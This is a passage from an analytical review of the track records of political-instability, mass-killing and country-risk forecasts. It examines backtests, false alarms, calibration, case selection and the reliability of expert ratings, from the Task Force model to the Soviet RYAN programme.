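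The political scientist James Vreeland objected to the factionalism variable. Polity's coders consider low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, when they judge whether a country is factional, so the model might be using early violence to predict later violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the formula, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. But their check doesn't address hindsight, because a coder who assesses a country's past politics may already know that it later collapsed.

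To turn risk scores into yes-or-no predictions, the researchers chose the cutoff at which the model was about equally accurate for onsets and stable cases. It correctly classified 80.3 percent of onsets and 81.8 percent of stable cases. A well-known rival set of variables, from the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, correctly classified about 71 percent of each on nearly the same cases. More complex methods, including neural networks, were not substantially better than the four-variable formula. The formula's accuracy fell only to about 75 percent when predicting four years ahead.

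Most warnings from a model with "over 80 percent accuracy" are false alarms, because onsets are so rare. Suppose that 2 percent of country-years have an onset, or 20 in 1,000. A model that correctly classifies 80 percent of onsets and 80 percent of stable country-years flags 16 of the 20 onsets, but also 196 of the 980 stable country-years. Only 16 of its 212 warnings, or about one in 13, come true.

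Goldstone and colleagues got almost exactly this result in their own wider test. They ranked all eligible countries for each year from 1995 to 2004 and treated the top fifth as predicted onsets. This group contained 18 of the 21 onsets, along with 233 country-years that stayed stable, so about one warning in 14 was right.

The paper also reports that 87 percent of the country-years in the highest tenth of risk had an onset two years later. This figure comes from the matched sample, which was built so that a quarter of all cases were onsets. In the test on all countries, the highest tenth contained 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11 percent.

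In the wider test, the researchers re-estimated the formula for each year from 1994 onward using only earlier data, as an analyst at the time could have done. But an analyst in 1994 could not have known which four variables to use, because the researchers had picked them using data up to 2003. That data included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. The other four, Guinea in 2000 and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004, were new to the researchers. The model placed all but Thailand in its top fifth, which is encouraging, but four onsets are too few to establish an accuracy rate.

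### Inflated probabilities and falling accuracy

King and Zeng (2001) had already criticized the Task Force's earlier models in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, the first independent scholarly evaluation of its work. They found methodological errors that made the reported probabilities of conflict too large, exaggerated the claimed forecasting performance, and biased the conclusions about causes in unpredictable directions. They nevertheless called the Task Force's data the best in existence on state failure, and said the corrections were easy to make, though their effects were very large.

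Sampling of the kind the Task Force used shows how a probability can become inflated. With three stable cases for every onset, the base rate in the sample is 25 percent. If the real base rate is 2 percent, there are 49 stable country-years for every onset, so each stable case in the sample stands for about 16 real ones. An analyst can correct for this by adjusting the odds:

real odds = sample odds × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.75) ≈ sample odds ÷ 16

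After correction, a probability of 50 percent in the sample becomes about 6 percent in the real world, and 87 percent becomes about 29 percent. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the countries, so an evaluator who looked only at the AUC would miss the error. King and Zeng's companion paper, *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (2001), reports that corrections for rare events can change risk estimates by as much as some previously published effects.

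Goldstone and colleagues followed this advice in 2010. They corrected their formula for the sampling before ranking countries and warned that the uncorrected scores were not estimates of risk. Their accuracy figures were challenged on different grounds in 2019.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, reassessed the 2010 model over different periods. Its predictive power varied substantially. It peaked in 1995–2004 and was relatively poor in more recent years. Goldstone and colleagues had used that same decade, 1995–2004, for their wider test, so the published figures came from the period when the model performed best.

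Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not alone explain the decline. The uprisings were a plausible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model gives full autocracy the lowest risk of any regime type, other things being equal. The team also found similar problems in other researchers' attempts to predict nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

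The peak may also be partly due to how the researchers chose the four variables, since they already knew about most of the onsets of 1995–2004. If the causes of instability change, an analyst can re-estimate the formula every year and look for new variables. But if the variables fitted one decade partly by luck, only onsets after publication can show how good the model is.

In *A Probabilistic Measure of State Fragility*, Margalef (2026) used machine learning to estimate the probability of state failure in 160 countries. Margalef found that the main predictors were political and institutional, which matches part of Goldstone and colleagues' 2010 result.

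### The Early Warning Project's backtest

Every year, the Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, re-estimates its model of mass killing. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty that drops variables that add little predictive power. It uses about 30 risk factors to estimate the probability that a new mass killing will begin in each country within two years. *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* describes the resulting list of more than 160 countries as a starting point for further analysis and the top 30 as high-risk.

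To estimate the accuracy of its 2020 model, the Early Warning Project applied the same method to every year from 1994, as if the project had existed then. This produced 4,169 country-year estimates for a period with 33 onsets, with an AUC of 0.85. For 21 of the 33 onsets (64 percent), the country was on the top-30 lists from the two years before. A random list of 30 out of 160 countries would include about 19 percent. In three of the 12 misses (Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012), the model had too little data to make a forecast, which is a practical problem because countries in turmoil often have the poorest statistics.

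Warnings from this model were usually wrong too. When the project treated every country with a risk of 4 percent or more as high-risk, it caught 71 percent of the onsets but had about twenty false positives for each onset it caught. No cutoff produced more correct warnings than false ones.

Some of these false positives were not clearly mistakes. The model's risk estimate for Sierra Leone stayed above 10 percent from 1994 to 2003, but no new mass killing began. A risk of exactly 10 percent in each of five successive two-year periods would leave a 59 percent chance of no onset over the decade. Most of the model's inputs, such as infant mortality and population, change slowly, so it tends to identify periods of about five years when a country is in unusual danger. It is much less useful for predicting the year a mass killing will start.

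The project found no lasting decline of the kind that Bowlsby and colleagues saw in the Task Force model. The AUC of the project's model moved between 0.75 and 0.95 over the years without a clear trend. Yearly re-estimation may have helped, but the evidence is thin. Each year's figure comes from a five-year window centred on that year, and with 33 onsets in 27 years, a window contains only about six on average. A modest decline could easily go unnoticed.

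The project's figures also allow a rough check of calibration, though the arithmetic that follows is not the project's own. The average forecast was 8 percent for country-years with an onset in the next two years and 3 percent for the rest. Because the project forecasts every year for a two-year window, each onset should fall within two forecasts. The 33 onsets therefore account for about 66 of the 4,169 estimates:

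observed two-year rate = 66 ÷ 4,169 ≈ 1.6%

average forecast = (0.016 × 8%) + (0.984 × 3%) ≈ 3.1%

On average, the model put the risk at about twice the observed rate. Its forecasts implied about 64 onsets, and 33 occurred. The published averages are rounded, but even if the average forecast were 2.5 percent rather than 3 percent, the forecasts would imply about 54 onsets, and a shortfall that large would rarely occur by chance. One possible reason for the overstatement is that the project fitted its formula to data going back to 1945, including the unusual rise in mass killings around the end of the Cold War. If the overstatement applied evenly to all countries, a government that meant to act at a risk of 4 percent would be acting when the risk was about 2 percent.

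The project's live record is much shorter than its backtest. Between its first forecast in 2015 and the 2020 analysis, it counted only three new onsets: Ethiopia in 2015, and Myanmar and the Philippines in 2016. Two of the three countries were on its top-30 list. The project says this is too little data to judge the model.

The 2025–26 edition of the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* ranks Myanmar, Chad and Sudan highest, followed by India and Burkina Faso. It defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians, targeted as members of a group, within 12 months. Thirteen of the 30 inputs it lists, including repression of civil society, government censorship and political killings, come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a dataset that relies heavily on country experts' answers to standard questions.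 Errors that V-Dem's experts share will carry over into the forecasts, as with the Task Force's reliance on Polity.

Scoring this edition will depend partly on how the project classifies events. According to Geo News' *World conflicts hit peak in 2025* (2026), the siege and massacres in the Sudanese city of El-Fasher killed an estimated 60,000 people. Sudan was third on the list, but the model forecasts only new episodes, and Sudan was already at war. The project does count a new episode if a different group starts killing or becomes a target while other killings continue, and 55 percent of the onsets in its backtest were of this type. One example is the Taliban's killings in Afghanistan in 1996, which followed killings by government forces. Whether El-Fasher counts as a correct forecast depends on who the project decides was already killing whom, and on whether it had published its list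 before the massacres.

### How the choice of cases affects a backtest

The choice of cases can also make a backtest look too good. In *Candidacy and Trigger*, the independent researcher Kristian Sestak reports an AUC of up to 0.98 for predicting collapse (Sestak, 2026). This figure is not comparable with the Early Warning Project's 0.85.

Sestak's formula separates 29 collapses from 60 stable cases. The collapses include Syria's uprising in 2011, South Korea's currency crisis in 1997, the Thai coup of 2014 and the end of the Soviet Union. The Czech Republic and Slovakia each count as a collapse because Czechoslovakia split in 1993. The Task Force deliberately excluded that split because it was peaceful. The stable cases come from only 12 countries, each observed in the same five years. Sestak chose those years to avoid the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

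The test therefore measures whether a country heading for trouble looks different from a stable country in a fairly calm year. Officials need to know which of many fragile countries will break down, which is harder to determine. Sestak's comparison mostly leaves out the fragile countries that do not break down, which cause most of the false alarms in the other models.

The effect on the AUC can be large. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.98 when an analyst compares countries that collapsed with secure countries, and 0.70 when the comparison is with fragile countries that survived. If secure countries make up 40 percent of all quiet cases and fragile ones 60 percent, the AUC for the whole world is the weighted average:

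(0.4 × 0.98) + (0.6 × 0.70) ≈ 0.81

A researcher who tested the same model only against secure countries would report an AUC of 0.98. These numbers are invented, but the averaging holds for any AUC because an AUC is a share of pairs. Goldstone and colleagues matched countries within regions, which made their test harder. They also excluded from the matched sample any stable country that was about to become unstable, which made the test easier.

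The choice of years may also have helped Sestak's formula. Some of its inputs, such as the oil price, the gold price and an index of stock-market volatility, are the same for every country on a given day. Because all the stable cases come from just five years, the formula could partly be distinguishing years instead of countries. Many of the older collapses also lack market data, and Sestak filled the gaps with typical values from the other cases. None of the stable cases is from before 2005, so the filled-in values might also have helped to identify collapses.

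Sestak acknowledges that the 0.98 is the best result from several combinations of inputs tried on the same cases, and that a stricter procedure that allows for this selection lowers it to 0.91. Sestak also reports an AUC close to 1 for the break-up of states but only 0.79 for coups and 0.63 for currency crises. Countries that collapsed already looked different from stable ones ten years before collapsing, so the formula can identify vulnerable countries but not predict when they will collapse. Sestak attributes the timing to outside shocks.

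Sestak has also published a list of the 20 most and 20 least endangered countries, to be checked against events between 2026 and 2036. This will be a better test than the backtest because the outcomes are still unknown. But it leaves out the countries in the middle of the ranking, which officials would most need help telling apart.

### Forecasts published before the outcome

Few models have a scored record of live forecasts. One exception is the academic Atrocity Forecasting Project, which listed the 15 countries most at risk of a new genocide or politicide in 2011–15. Two project members, Goldsmith and Butcher, later scored the list in *Genocide Forecasting* against three outcomes: the Task Force's record of genocides and politicides, warnings from the United Nations' special advisers on genocide prevention, and cases that the campaign group Genocide Watch moved up to its "extermination"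 stage. They added the last two measures because the Task Force recorded only two onsets in the period.

In the reported results, the 15-country list included 33 percent of the countries with UN warnings, 44 percent of those on the Genocide Watch measure and 50 percent of those in the Task Force's record. A random list of 15 of the 142 countries would include about 11 percent on average. The AUCs for the three outcomes were 0.86, 0.81 and 0.96, respectively. The 0.96 is based on two onsets, one in the Central African Republic, which ranked first on the list, and one in Iraq, which was not on it.

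The UN figure seems slightly too low. Burundi was ninth on the list and received a UN warning in 2015, but Goldsmith and Butcher's results table omits it. Counting Burundi gives five countries out of 13, or 38 percent.

A more serious problem is that the project made its forecasts with data up to 2010 but did not present them until August 2012, after some of the events had happened. The forecasts for 2011 still test the formula on data it had not used, but they are not live forecasts, because the researchers could have seen the Libyan and Syrian wars before settling on a model. The table below, recalculated from Goldsmith and Butcher's data, separates the countries that first met each measure after the list came out.

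| Outcome | Countries affected, 2011–15 | Of these, on the list | Countries first affected in 2013–15 | Of these, on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN warning | 13 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Genocide Watch "extermination" stage | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Task Force genocide or politicide | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All four successes on the Genocide Watch measure date from 2011, and the list missed all three later cases, in Iraq, Nigeria and South Sudan. On the UN warnings measure, it included three of the nine countries first affected after publication, which is still about three times as many as expected by chance. One of the three was the Central African Republic. According to Goldsmith and Butcher, the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, signalled serious concern there only after a coup in 2013. However, a UN warning is itself a judgement about danger and doesn't show that a genocide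 took place.

Goldsmith and Butcher also compared the list with yearly forecasts by Barbara Harff and Ted Robert Gurr, who had developed the standard dataset on genocides. Over three years, 17.8 percent of the project's entries and 14.9 percent of Harff and Gurr's received UN warnings in the year concerned. The difference was not statistically significant.

For 2016–20, the project published another list of 15 countries. It omitted Myanmar and the Philippines, the two countries where the Early Warning Project recorded new mass killings in 2016. Myanmar had been sixth on the previous list. The two projects define their events differently, so one or both omissions may not count as misses under the forecasters' own definition, but a government trying to anticipate new mass violence against civilians would have wanted both countries on the list.

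The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, has a larger live record. Every month since June 2018, it has published machine-learning forecasts of the number of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reported that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023.

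These results are hard to interpret without a simple forecast for comparison, which PRIO does not provide with its figures. Large wars often last for years, so an analyst who copied the previous year's ten deadliest countries might do about as well. The results also concern the level of violence, not onsets, so a correct forecast that Ukraine would remain among the deadliest countries is little evidence that the system can anticipate a new war.

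A forecast's usefulness also depends on which kinds of violence it covers. PRIO's figures cover deaths in fighting that involves a state, and on that measure about 7,200 people had died in Sudan in 2025 when it published its forecast for 2026. The estimated death toll in El-Fasher alone was about eight times as high, but massacres of civilians are counted in a separate category. A nearly perfect forecast of battle deaths could therefore give no warning of a massacre on that scale. PRIO's projection for Sudan in 2026 had more than doubled within a month. This shows that the system responds to events, but also that its longer-range forecasts can change a great deal after violence has already worsened.

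VIEWS has also organised a stricter test. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes the rules and one of the entries. Teams had to forecast battle deaths for each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025 and state how uncertain each forecast was. They submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024, and the organisers stored them until the outcomes were known, which ruled out hindsight and later changes to the model. Interim standings from PRIO put the entry by Randahl and Vegelius close behind the leader at country level. A committee of experts was to make the final assessment after the last month. The ranking alone does not show how much better the leader was than a simple rule.

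In a project report, PRIO (2026) gave VIEWS the top mark for ensuring the accuracy and reliability of its results, citing peer review and systematic validation with public code. Public code lets outsiders repeat the evaluation. But journal reviewers assess the method, usually before anyone can know whether its latest forecasts were right.

Forecasts of more common events can be scored much faster. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, runs a Conflict Alert System, also called CAST but unrelated to the Fund for Peace's instrument. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system forecasts the number of violent events in each country for successive four-week periods, and ACLED publishes accuracy figures for past forecasts alongside the new ones. ACLED (2025) reported that 1,184 more events occurred worldwide in May 2025 than the 14,583 it had forecast, a difference of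 8 percent.

The forecast of the world total was more accurate than many of the national forecasts because errors in different countries partly cancel out. Among countries and territories with at least 20 violent events that month, only five forecasts came within 5 percent of the actual number. The forecasts were much too low for India, Palestine and Ukraine, and much too high for Iraq. ACLED records thousands of events a month, so it can detect such errors within weeks, whereas the Early Warning Project had three onsets to learn from in its first five years. But most of ACLED's events occur in places that are already violent, so a good monthly score is weak evidence that the system could anticipate the first massacre in a peaceful country.

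## The track record of expert ratings of political risk

Publishers have sold expert ratings of political risk since about 1980, but researchers have seldom checked them against later events. The few tests that exist suggest that countries with poor ratings suffer more trouble on average, though they give little support for using a rating to predict which country will have the next crisis.

Cost is one reason for the shortage of tests. According to Sottilotta's doctoral thesis, *Concept and Measurement of Political Risk*, three researchers who set out to compare eleven measures of country risk could compare only four, partly because the others were too expensive or their publishers restricted access. Most scholars have also studied something other than the accuracy of the ratings. Hoti and McAleer (2002), in *Country Risk Ratings*, reviewed 50 published studies and found that the outcome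 studied was usually the rescheduling of a country's debt. Thirty of the studies used no political variable. The second most common outcome was a rating agency's own score, and studies of that outcome can show what moves a rating but not whether it was right.

### Ratings and investors' losses

Llewellyn Howell and Chaddick published the first substantial test in 1994. They compared projections made in 1986 by *The Economist*, Business Environment Risk Intelligence (BERI) and Political Risk Services (PRS, later the PRS Group) with American investors' losses to political events between 1987 and 1992.

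No public register of such losses existed, so Howell and Chaddick scored 36 countries on their own scale from 0 to 10. According to Sottilotta, they started with payments by the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a US government agency that insured American companies abroad. The payments covered expropriation, war damage, civil strife and currency that investors could not convert into dollars. They added information from news reports, company reports and interviews. The PRS ratings had the highest correlation with losses, followed by BERI's, and *The Economist*'s had the lowest.

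That order is uncertain because it is based on only 36 countries. If a rating had a correlation of 0.5 with losses, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the order of two ratings could easily reverse in another sample. When another researcher, Nel, repeated the exercise for 1994–2004, the results differed. *Political Risk Spreads* (Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues, 2014) notes that Nel's correlations were based on 14 countries. In a sample that small, the interval around a correlation of 0.5 includes zero.

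The loss scale also mixes danger with exposure. Suppose American companies make four claims on 200 insurance contracts in one country and two claims on ten contracts in another. The first country has more losses, but the second has ten times as many claims per contract. A country so dangerous that nobody invests there would have no losses. Arel-Bundock, Peinhardt and Pond, in *Political Risk Insurance*, have since assembled data on more than 5,000 OPIC contracts issued since 1961 and all the claims filed under them. An analyst could use these data to calculate claim rates and score old ratings against those instead of the loss scale.

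Howell tested two of the three ratings again in Asia. In *Asia at risk*, Howell and Xie (1996) found that the models of BERI and *The Economist* forecast better where a theory supported their choice of variables, and that both included conditions that clearly pointed to future trouble for investors. They thought that existing models could guide investment if their publishers revised them. In *Evaluating Political Risk Forecasting Models*, Howell (2014) still complained that few ratings dealt explicitly with the future, though he named those of PRS and BERI and the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG) among the exceptions. By then he was a senior advisor emeritus for the PRS Group, which publishes the ICRG. He may have had no tie to the firm when he ranked its projections first in 1994, but his later role is a reason to want independent confirmation of that result.

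Bekaert and colleagues supplied part of that confirmation, using the ICRG's political ratings. They collected OPIC claims from 1984 onward, including claims the agency had denied, and took the first claim in each of 20 countries. For each of the 48 months before the event behind the claim, they subtracted the average rating of all emerging markets from the country's own rating, to remove any drift that affected emerging markets generally. The 20 countries had clearly worse ratings than the average beforehand, and the gap widened as the event approached. The decline also appeared when they looked back only one, two or three years.

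This is decent evidence that the ratings contain some advance information, but all 20 countries in the test had a claim. An investor who sees a rating fall needs to know how often such a fall is not followed by a claim. If another 60 countries had had similar declines without a claim, only a quarter of the declines would have been correct warnings, and the averages for the 20 countries would be the same.

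A second test by Bekaert and colleagues included quiet countries. They compiled terms for events such as seizures of property, damage to company operations and insurgency, searched for them in English-language news about 43 countries, and calculated the share of each country's coverage that mentioned such events each year. Worse ICRG ratings predicted more of this coverage a year later and, to a lesser extent, three and five years later. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of rated risk was associated with an increase in coverage about half as large as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of coverage. The relation was strongest for wars, insurgencies and social unrest.

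Those events are also the most likely to be under way already when raters assign their scores. A country at war gets a poor rating this year and appears in war reports next year, which makes the rating look predictive even if no rater foresaw the outbreak. Bekaert and colleagues adjusted their estimates for the tendency of news coverage to persist, but they did not test new conflicts separately. They make only a limited claim for the ratings, which they compare with bond ratings. A portfolio of junk bonds predictably has more defaults than a portfolio of safe ones, even though nobody can say which bond will default.

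Ratings may fall because raters notice conditions that lead to trouble, or because they react to bad news. *Measures of Political Risk* (2016) argues that experts' perceptions follow recent trends more than the underlying probabilities. If a country grows quickly for several years without political reform, investors arrive and its perceived risk falls, although a project that will last for decades may be no safer than before. The slow decline in ratings before OPIC claims counts against the strongest version of this argument, since ratings that only followed events would not have worsened years in advance. But raters may still have been reacting to earlier and smaller troubles in the same countries.

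Some publishers now use past losses to set their ratings. When the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson recalibrated its political-risk ratings to historical claims and losses, some ratings for rare but catastrophic events such as expropriation went down, and some for currency problems went up. This suggests that the earlier ratings had overstated how often the rare events occur relative to the common ones. The company also recalculated its historical ratings by the new method, which makes the series consistent. But because the revised ratings are partly based on those losses, a fair test against the same losses would have to use the ratings that clients saw at the time.

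### Ratings before the Arab uprisings

Protests spread across the Arab world after the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in December 2010, and by mid-February the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt had lost power. Sottilotta looked up how five organisations had rated the region before the protests: PRS, the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the Italian and Belgian export-credit insurers SACE and ONDD, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

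Before the Arab Spring, PRS, SACE and the EIU did not rank any of the countries about to go through dramatic political change among their 15 riskiest. The OECD put only one of the Arab autocracies about to face uprisings, Yemen, in its highest risk category. ONDD put Egypt, Tunisia and Syria in the same category as Malta and New Zealand for the risk of war and political violence.

Requiring a country to appear in the top 15 is a strict test, because a country can miss it and still rank as high-risk. The last column of the table therefore shows the percentage of other countries that each list ranked as safer than Tunisia or Egypt, averaged over the two and calculated from Sottilotta's ranks. Random ranks would give about 50 percent.

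| Rating | Tunisia's rank | Egypt's rank | Other countries ranked safer, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS, October 2010 | 93rd of 140 | 32nd of 140 | 56% |
| SACE, 2008 | 109th of 209 | 62nd of 209 | 59% |
| EIU, 2009–10 | 134th of 165 | 106th of 165 | 27% |

PRS and SACE did about as well as chance on these two countries taken together, although both placed Egypt in the riskiest third. The EIU did much worse, rating Tunisia as more stable than Italy, France or the United Kingdom. Yet its index was the most directly relevant to the event, since it was meant to measure the threat that social protest posed to governments.

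Much of the EIU's error could have come from its formula, which gave full autocracies the same stability score as democracies and marked down only the hybrid regimes in between. An expert could accurately describe Tunisia as a dictatorship, and the formula would treat that description as evidence of stability. In 1994 Howell and Chaddick had criticised *The Economist*'s older model for treating authoritarian rule as a source of instability. The newer index was closer to their view, but the uprisings then broke out in autocracies.

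The formula also gave half its weight to economic distress, measured by three indicators, and half to underlying vulnerability, measured by twelve. Tunisia's economy grew by about 3 percent in both 2009 and 2010, and Egypt's by about 5 percent, while much of Europe was in a deep recession or just coming out of one. This weighting tends to give a growing dictatorship a lower risk rating than a democracy in a slump, whatever the experts know about the dictatorship's police or its unemployed graduates.

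Judgement played a larger part at PRS, whose country experts score the components directly. Between October 2010 and January 2011, they cut Tunisia's rating sharply but hardly changed Egypt's. Sottilotta points out that none of the five systems appeared to allow for unrest spreading from one country to another, so the design may also explain part of this error. But a component such as "Government Stability" still allowed experts to lower Egypt's score after Tunisia's dictator fell.

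SACE built its index from other organisations' published data instead of asking its own experts, and it also missed the uprisings. This suggests that replacing a panel with ready-made indicators would not have solved the problem, although published scores for such things as "voice and accountability" often depend on expert opinion themselves. Recalculating the totals from the experts' original component scores, under different assumptions about autocracies, would separate judgement from design more cleanly. It would show that the formula was at fault if Tunisia and Egypt rose sharply, or that the experts had missed the danger if the two countries stayed where they were.

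Sottilotta's own statistical analysis compares ONDD's 2012 ratings across regime types. Autocracies and hybrid regimes had higher rated risks of war than democracies, even after adjustment for the size of the economy and income from natural resources. Sottilotta takes this as further evidence that political risk depends on regime type. However, the outcome in this analysis is itself a rating, and ONDD issued it after the uprisings, when any rater would have considered autocracies less stable than before.

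The Arab Spring uprisings were connected. Protesters in Egypt were responding partly to events in Tunisia, so counting each affected country as a separate failure would overstate the evidence against the ratings. The ratings are also connected. Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, cites research in which a single common factor explained more than half of the variation in International Country Risk Guide (ICRG) ratings across 42 markets. A mistaken belief about autocracies, shared by many raters, could cause misses across a whole region.

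Checking only the countries that had uprisings also leaves out false alarms, and it cannot show how often the same assumption had been right. Most Arab autocracies had survived for decades, so a rater who called them stable every year would have been right nearly every year until 2011. Bekaert and colleagues add that analysts may have given the uprisings a small probability that was correct at the time, but nobody can check this because the organisations published ranks and categories instead of probabilities. The case does show that five systems built in different ways could all fail to single out the same danger.

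### A ranking from paired votes

The Early Warning Project has run a yearly survey that relies on judgement alone, alongside its statistical model of mass killing, which has the longer record. The survey is open to anyone interested (Early Warning Project, *About Crowd Forecasting*), so the voters are not necessarily experts. Each December, voters see two countries at a time and choose the one more likely to have a new mass killing the following year.

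Comparing countries in pairs spares people the hard task of deciding whether a country's risk is 1 or 3 percent. The simplest way to turn the votes into a ranking is to calculate how often each country was chosen when it appeared. A country chosen in 14 of 18 pairings would score 78 percent. More elaborate methods also account for which countries it was compared with, because being chosen over Syria is stronger evidence of perceived danger than being chosen over Norway. These methods rank the countries but don't estimate probabilities.

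The Early Warning Project's *Early Warning Comparison Survey* reports that participation fell sharply, from 10,825 votes in 2018 to 1,148 in December 2021. The 2021 votes came from 41 sessions and at most 41 people, since the project could not tell whether anyone had voted in more than one session. The 160 countries form 12,720 possible pairs of countries, and the votes could have covered at most 9 percent of them.

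The project reports an average of about 18 ratings per country, although 1,148 votes, each comparing two of 160 countries, would give about 14. Even with 18 ratings, a score of 78 percent has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 19 percentage points. Changing two answers could have moved that score to 67 or 89 percent. By the project's count, only seven votes separated Iraq, in first place, from Sierra Leone, in 30th. With the more than 150 ratings per country that the project reports for 2018, the margin would have been under seven points. But more votes from the same few people would not correct a mistake they shared.

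Voters may also have misunderstood the question, which was meant to cover only new mass killings. Of the 30 highest-ranked countries, 11 already had a mass killing under way. That proportion alone is weak evidence of a misunderstanding, because more than half of the onsets in the model's backtest came in countries where other killings were already in progress. The model's own top 30 that year included 13 such countries.

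The survey's top ten included Iraq, Syria and Nigeria, which each already had both a state-led mass killing and one led by another armed group, so fewer further killings there could count as new episodes under the project's definition. The project concluded that voters probably had not separated the risk of a new episode from the continuation of an old one. It could have tested this by asking about onset and continuation separately and comparing the answers.

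The project says it does not know how accurate the survey is, and it recommends the statistical model to people who want an accurate assessment. The 2021 survey was the ninth, so earlier rankings can be checked against what happened. But new mass killings are so rare that nine years would contain perhaps a dozen. That is enough to detect a useless ranking, but too few to distinguish a fair one from a good one. The project also ran a pool in which people gave probabilities for selected countries, and later paused it to analyse the data.

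### The missing test of the Fragile States Index

The Fragile States Index has a far larger audience than the survey, and its annual editions go back to the mid-2000s, so analysts have had plenty of material to test it. Yet nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of those editions with later onsets that reports how many the index caught, how many false alarms it raised and how it performed against a simple rule. The Fund for Peace warns that its ratings are not necessarily forecasts. That is a fair reply to critics who say the index has failed, but officials who use it for early warning still lack evidence that they should.

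A test that counts ongoing wars would overstate how well the index predicts new ones. Suppose that 25 of 178 countries are at war, all 25 wars continue next year, and three new wars begin. An index that ranks the 25 countries highest, because their wars have already raised their scores, and orders the rest at random would have an AUC of about 0.95 for predicting which countries will be at war next year, but only 0.5 for predicting new wars. A proper test would exclude countries already at war, use each edition as the Fund first published it, and check whether adding the index to a list of countries with recent violence improves predictions.

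### Disagreement among V-Dem's experts

V-Dem, the source of many inputs to the Early Warning Project's model, has done more than most producers of ratings to deal with disagreement among experts. It normally seeks at least five experts for each question about a country and publishes a range of uncertainty with its estimates. Its statistical model treats the true condition of a country as something that each expert sees with some error:

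perceived level = true level + expert's error

The expert then chooses the answer whose boundaries contain the level they perceive, often on a scale from 0 to 4. Experts can set these boundaries differently. If a strict expert gives a country 2 for media freedom and a lenient one gives it 3, they may have seen the same conditions. To check for this, V-Dem has some experts rate several countries and asks experts to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary countries. If the strict expert also gives the imaginary countries lower marks, the model attributes the gap to strictness and adjusts for it. It also estimates how large each expert's errors tend to be and gives less weight to experts whose answers fit poorly with the rest.

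That last step makes sense for measuring present conditions but is a drawback for early warning, because an expert who notices a danger before the others will look unreliable for a while. The model also cannot detect an error that all the experts share, because it assesses each expert mainly by comparison with the others.

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this second problem in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). Ratings based on expert judgement, including V-Dem's, showed a worldwide decline of democracy over the previous decade. Little and Meng looked at indicators that require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because threats to democracy were getting more attention. They accepted that leaders might also be undermining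 democracy in ways the indicators missed.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem replied that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of democracy and that constructing them also involves choices. A government can harass newspapers and pack courts for years before it loses or cancels an election. They also checked V-Dem's data for signs that the experts had grown more pessimistic and found little. Another critic, Michael Miller, argued that Little and Meng's indicators work especially badly in democracies, which is where backsliding begins. The replies weaken the case for a large shared bias but can't rule out a small one, because there is no independent measure of the true level of democracy to check the experts' ratings against.

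How such a bias affects a warning model depends on which countries are rated too harshly. If experts became equally pessimistic about every country, the ranking of countries would stay the same, but the model's probabilities could become too high. If they became more pessimistic mainly about countries in the news, the ranking would change too. The dispute is about trends in democracy, and neither side tested whether the ratings predict violence.

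### RYAN, an indicator list without a scoring rule

In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first and wanted officers abroad to watch for signs of preparation. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, copied the instructions and later published them with the historian Christopher Andrew. The signs included lights burning late in government offices and a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid.

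Gordievsky recalled that many officers did not believe an attack was coming, but Moscow required them to report alarming signs anyway and treated their reports as evidence. An officer who left something out risked being blamed for missing a war, and nobody counted false alarms. A 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, also describes a KGB computer model that rated Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The rating was 45 percent in 1984, when the KGB considered 60 percent the minimum for safety.

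In November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. The Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders may have genuinely feared an attack. The historian Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that RYAN was still at an early stage and that the exercise did not bring the two sides close to war. The programme clearly produced false warnings, but how far they influenced Soviet leaders is still uncertain.

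Such a list can mislead even diligent observers. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, and officers report ten signs, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. An analyst who treats the signs as independent will double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024, and conclude that the chance of an attack is about one in two. But if a single military exercise explains all ten signs, they amount to one sign, and the chance is about one in 500.

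## Studies that scored experts and models on the same cases

Comparing a model's record on one set of events with a panel's record on another cannot show which method predicts better, because some events are easier to predict than others. A panel with an AUC of 0.75 on coups might be more skilful than a model with an AUC of 0.85 on mass killings. A fair comparison scores both methods on the same cases, with forecasts made on the same date. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for state failure or mass killing, but researchers have compared experts and models on ordinary political trends, currency crises, bank failures, hunger and violent crime.

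### Political experts against simple rules

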